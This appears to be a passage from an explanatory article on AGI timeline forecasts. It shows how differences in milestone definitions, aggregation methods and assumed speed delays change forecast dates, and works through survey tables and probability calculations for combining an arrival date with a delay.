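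FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks such changes for a group of forecasters. Its definition covers speed as well as cost: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". It acknowledges that some of the forecasters fit this definition somewhat loosely, so its chart is more reliable for following one person over time than for comparing two people. Every forecaster in the chart who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

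### Legg's forecast and Kruel's other interviews

Kruel's interviews contain some of the older dates that people still quote. These are the years by which five respondents saw each chance of reaching the milestone, assuming no global catastrophe:

| Respondent | Milestone the respondent had in mind | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | Human-level AI | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
| Shane Legg | Human-level AI | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
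| Nils Nilsson | Machines that can do about 80% of human jobs | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | Human-level AI | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Michael Littman | Human-level AI | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |

Nilsson's 50 percent date is 22 years later than Legg's, but he wasn't necessarily more pessimistic. His milestone was about jobs, many of which require a body or emotional skill. Legg might have given a similar date for that milestone.

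Even respondents who accepted the wording had doubts about their answers. Demski said he had doubled and halved his estimates within minutes as he thought about them, and Rohrer called his estimates wild guesses. Littman, in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, thought the survey revealed more about researchers' state of mind than about the future.

Legg also published a forecast on December 31, 2011. He gave a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the late side, with a mean of 2028 and a mode, or most likely year, of 2025. The year 2028 also appears in the forecast he gave Kruel, but the later dates differ. If the distribution starts at the end of 2011, its 50 percent date is about 2027 and its 90 percent date is about 2036, while the 90 percent date he gave Kruel was 2050. A headline year can be a mean, a median or a mode, and two forecasts with the same headline year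 can differ on other dates.

He was more specific about an intermediate step, an impressive "proto-AGI" that he expected within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, mostly learned, and to solve simple new problems. Some LessWrong readers later thought that Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022, fitted this description, which would make his forecast about three years too early. They could make this comparison because he had listed the abilities.

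### A procedure for comparing two forecasts

Before comparing two dates, a reader can write out the same details for each forecast:

1. The abilities the AI needs, including whether they cover physical and emotional work.
2. The comparison group, such as average adults, typical workers or top professionals.
3. The speed, or the fact that the forecaster didn't set one.
4. The cost limit, if any.
5. Whether the milestone is feasibility (someone could build the system) or adoption (people are using it).

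Forecast dates can also differ in what they mean and what they assume. A 50 percent date, the year by which the chance of HLMI reaches 50 percent, is different from the most likely year, and groups can combine their members' answers in different ways. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90, 30 and 30 percent. The average is 50 percent, so a survey that averages them reports 2047 as its 50 percent date, but the median is only 30 percent. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported median answers.

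The HLMI and Forecasting Research Institute dates, 2047 and 2050, look as if they agree until a reader writes out the details:

| | HLMI, 2023 survey | AGI, 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Comparison group | Human workers | 90th-percentile professionals |
| Speed | Unstated | Unstated |
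| Cost | Less than a worker | Up to five times a worker |
| Feasibility or adoption | Feasibility | On sale, and most panelists agree it exists |
| What the date means | 50% chance, if nothing seriously disrupts science | Median year, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The next step is to work out which way each difference moves the date. Leaving out physical work and allowing a higher cost make the panel's milestone easier to reach, so they should make its date earlier. Requiring a product on sale and the agreement of other panelists should make it later. The comparison group could move the date either way, because "better than human workers" might mean better than typical workers or better than all of them.

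Some differences are easy to adjust for. Removing the panel's assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 moves its date from 2050 to about 2057, as calculated above. If a forecaster gives a firm estimate that companies need two years to turn a feasible system into a product, the reader can add that to a feasibility date. But nobody has measured how many years physical work adds, so a reader can't convert the HLMI date into the panel's milestone or say which group is more optimistic.

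Sometimes a reader can't convert a forecast exactly from one definition to another but can still put a limit on the date. If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then B will be met no later than A. For example, a system that outperforms people at a lower cost than theirs also meets a definition that allows up to five times their cost. A forecaster who gives 2040 for the stricter definition should give 2040 or earlier for the looser one, as long as the definitions are otherwise the same.

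It is best not to compare forecasts when the missing details could change the date by decades. *State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so the prediction can't be graded a year later. The report graded its previous year's predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong, so not defining AGI is a weakness by its own standards.

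Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is easier to use because Anthropic described what it meant by the term. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, notes that the description includes running many copies at fairly high speed, and infers that such AI could automate all or virtually all AI research and development. A reader could compare this with the automated coder, though research involves more than coding.

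### Adding a delay to a date

Many forecasts give a date for an ability without saying how fast the AI will be. To convert such a forecast into a date for real-time AI, a reader can add the delay until the AI runs fast enough, which depends on its slowdown factor and how quickly it speeds up. Both the date and the delay are uncertain, so the reader has to combine their probabilities.

Suppose human-level ability is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2045. The delay is zero with a probability of 1/2, and 2 years or 10 years with a probability of 1/4 each. If speed doubles every two years, the longer delays correspond to slowdown factors of 2 and 32. If the delay doesn't depend on the arrival date, there are nine possible outcomes:

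| Ability arrives | No delay | 2-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 (1/6) | 2032 (1/12) | 2040 (1/12) |
| 2035 | 2035 (1/6) | 2037 (1/12) | 2045 (1/12) |
| 2045 | 2045 (1/6) | 2047 (1/12) | 2055 (1/12) |

Each probability is the chance of the arrival date multiplied by the chance of the delay, such as 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for real-time AI in 2030. Adding them in order of date gives the chance that real-time AI has arrived by each year:

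| By | Chance |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 17% |
| 2032 | 25% |
| 2035 | 42% |
| 2037 | 50% |
| 2040 | 58% |
| 2045 | 83% |
| 2047 | 92% |
| 2055 | 100% |

The chance of real-time human-level AI reaches 50 percent in 2037. The median date for human-level ability alone is 2035, and the median delay before AI with that ability runs in real time is zero years. Adding those two medians gives 2035, when the chance of real-time AI is only 42 percent.

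Medians can't simply be added, because a median ignores how far away the other possibilities are. If the 10-year delay were 100 years, the median delay would still be zero. Means can be added, so a mean arrival date of about 2036.7 and a mean delay of 3 years give a mean date of about 2039.7 for real-time AI. But a mean can be misleading too, because one very long delay can move it a long way even if that delay is unlikely.

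The difference can be large in real forecasts. Lifland's median estimate for reaching the superhuman coder's speed and cost was 6.9 months, with an 80 percent interval of 1 to 48 months. The mean of the lognormal distribution he used is about 22 months, more than three times the median. He and Jurkovic therefore ran many simulations, drawing a value for each step and adding up the values in each run.

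The result also depends on whether the delay is linked to the date. A fall in investment could make the ability arrive later and also slow work on speeding it up, so late dates would tend to come with long delays. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed this kind of link between their steps. Late dates could instead come with short delays, because chips would have had longer to improve and the first system might already run close to real time.

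With the same odds for each date and each delay, the strongest possible links give these results:

| Link between date and delay | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Later ability comes with a longer delay | 2035 | 2055 |
| No link | 2037 | 2047 |
| Later ability comes with a shorter delay | 2040 | 2045 |

The mean is 2039.7 in every case. When late ability comes with a long delay, adding the medians happens to give the right 50 percent date, but the chance of waiting until 2055 rises from 1 in 12 to 1 in 4. When late ability comes with a short delay, real-time AI is certain by 2045. A forecaster who publishes separate estimates for the ability and the delay should also say how they are linked, because readers need that to work out the combined date.
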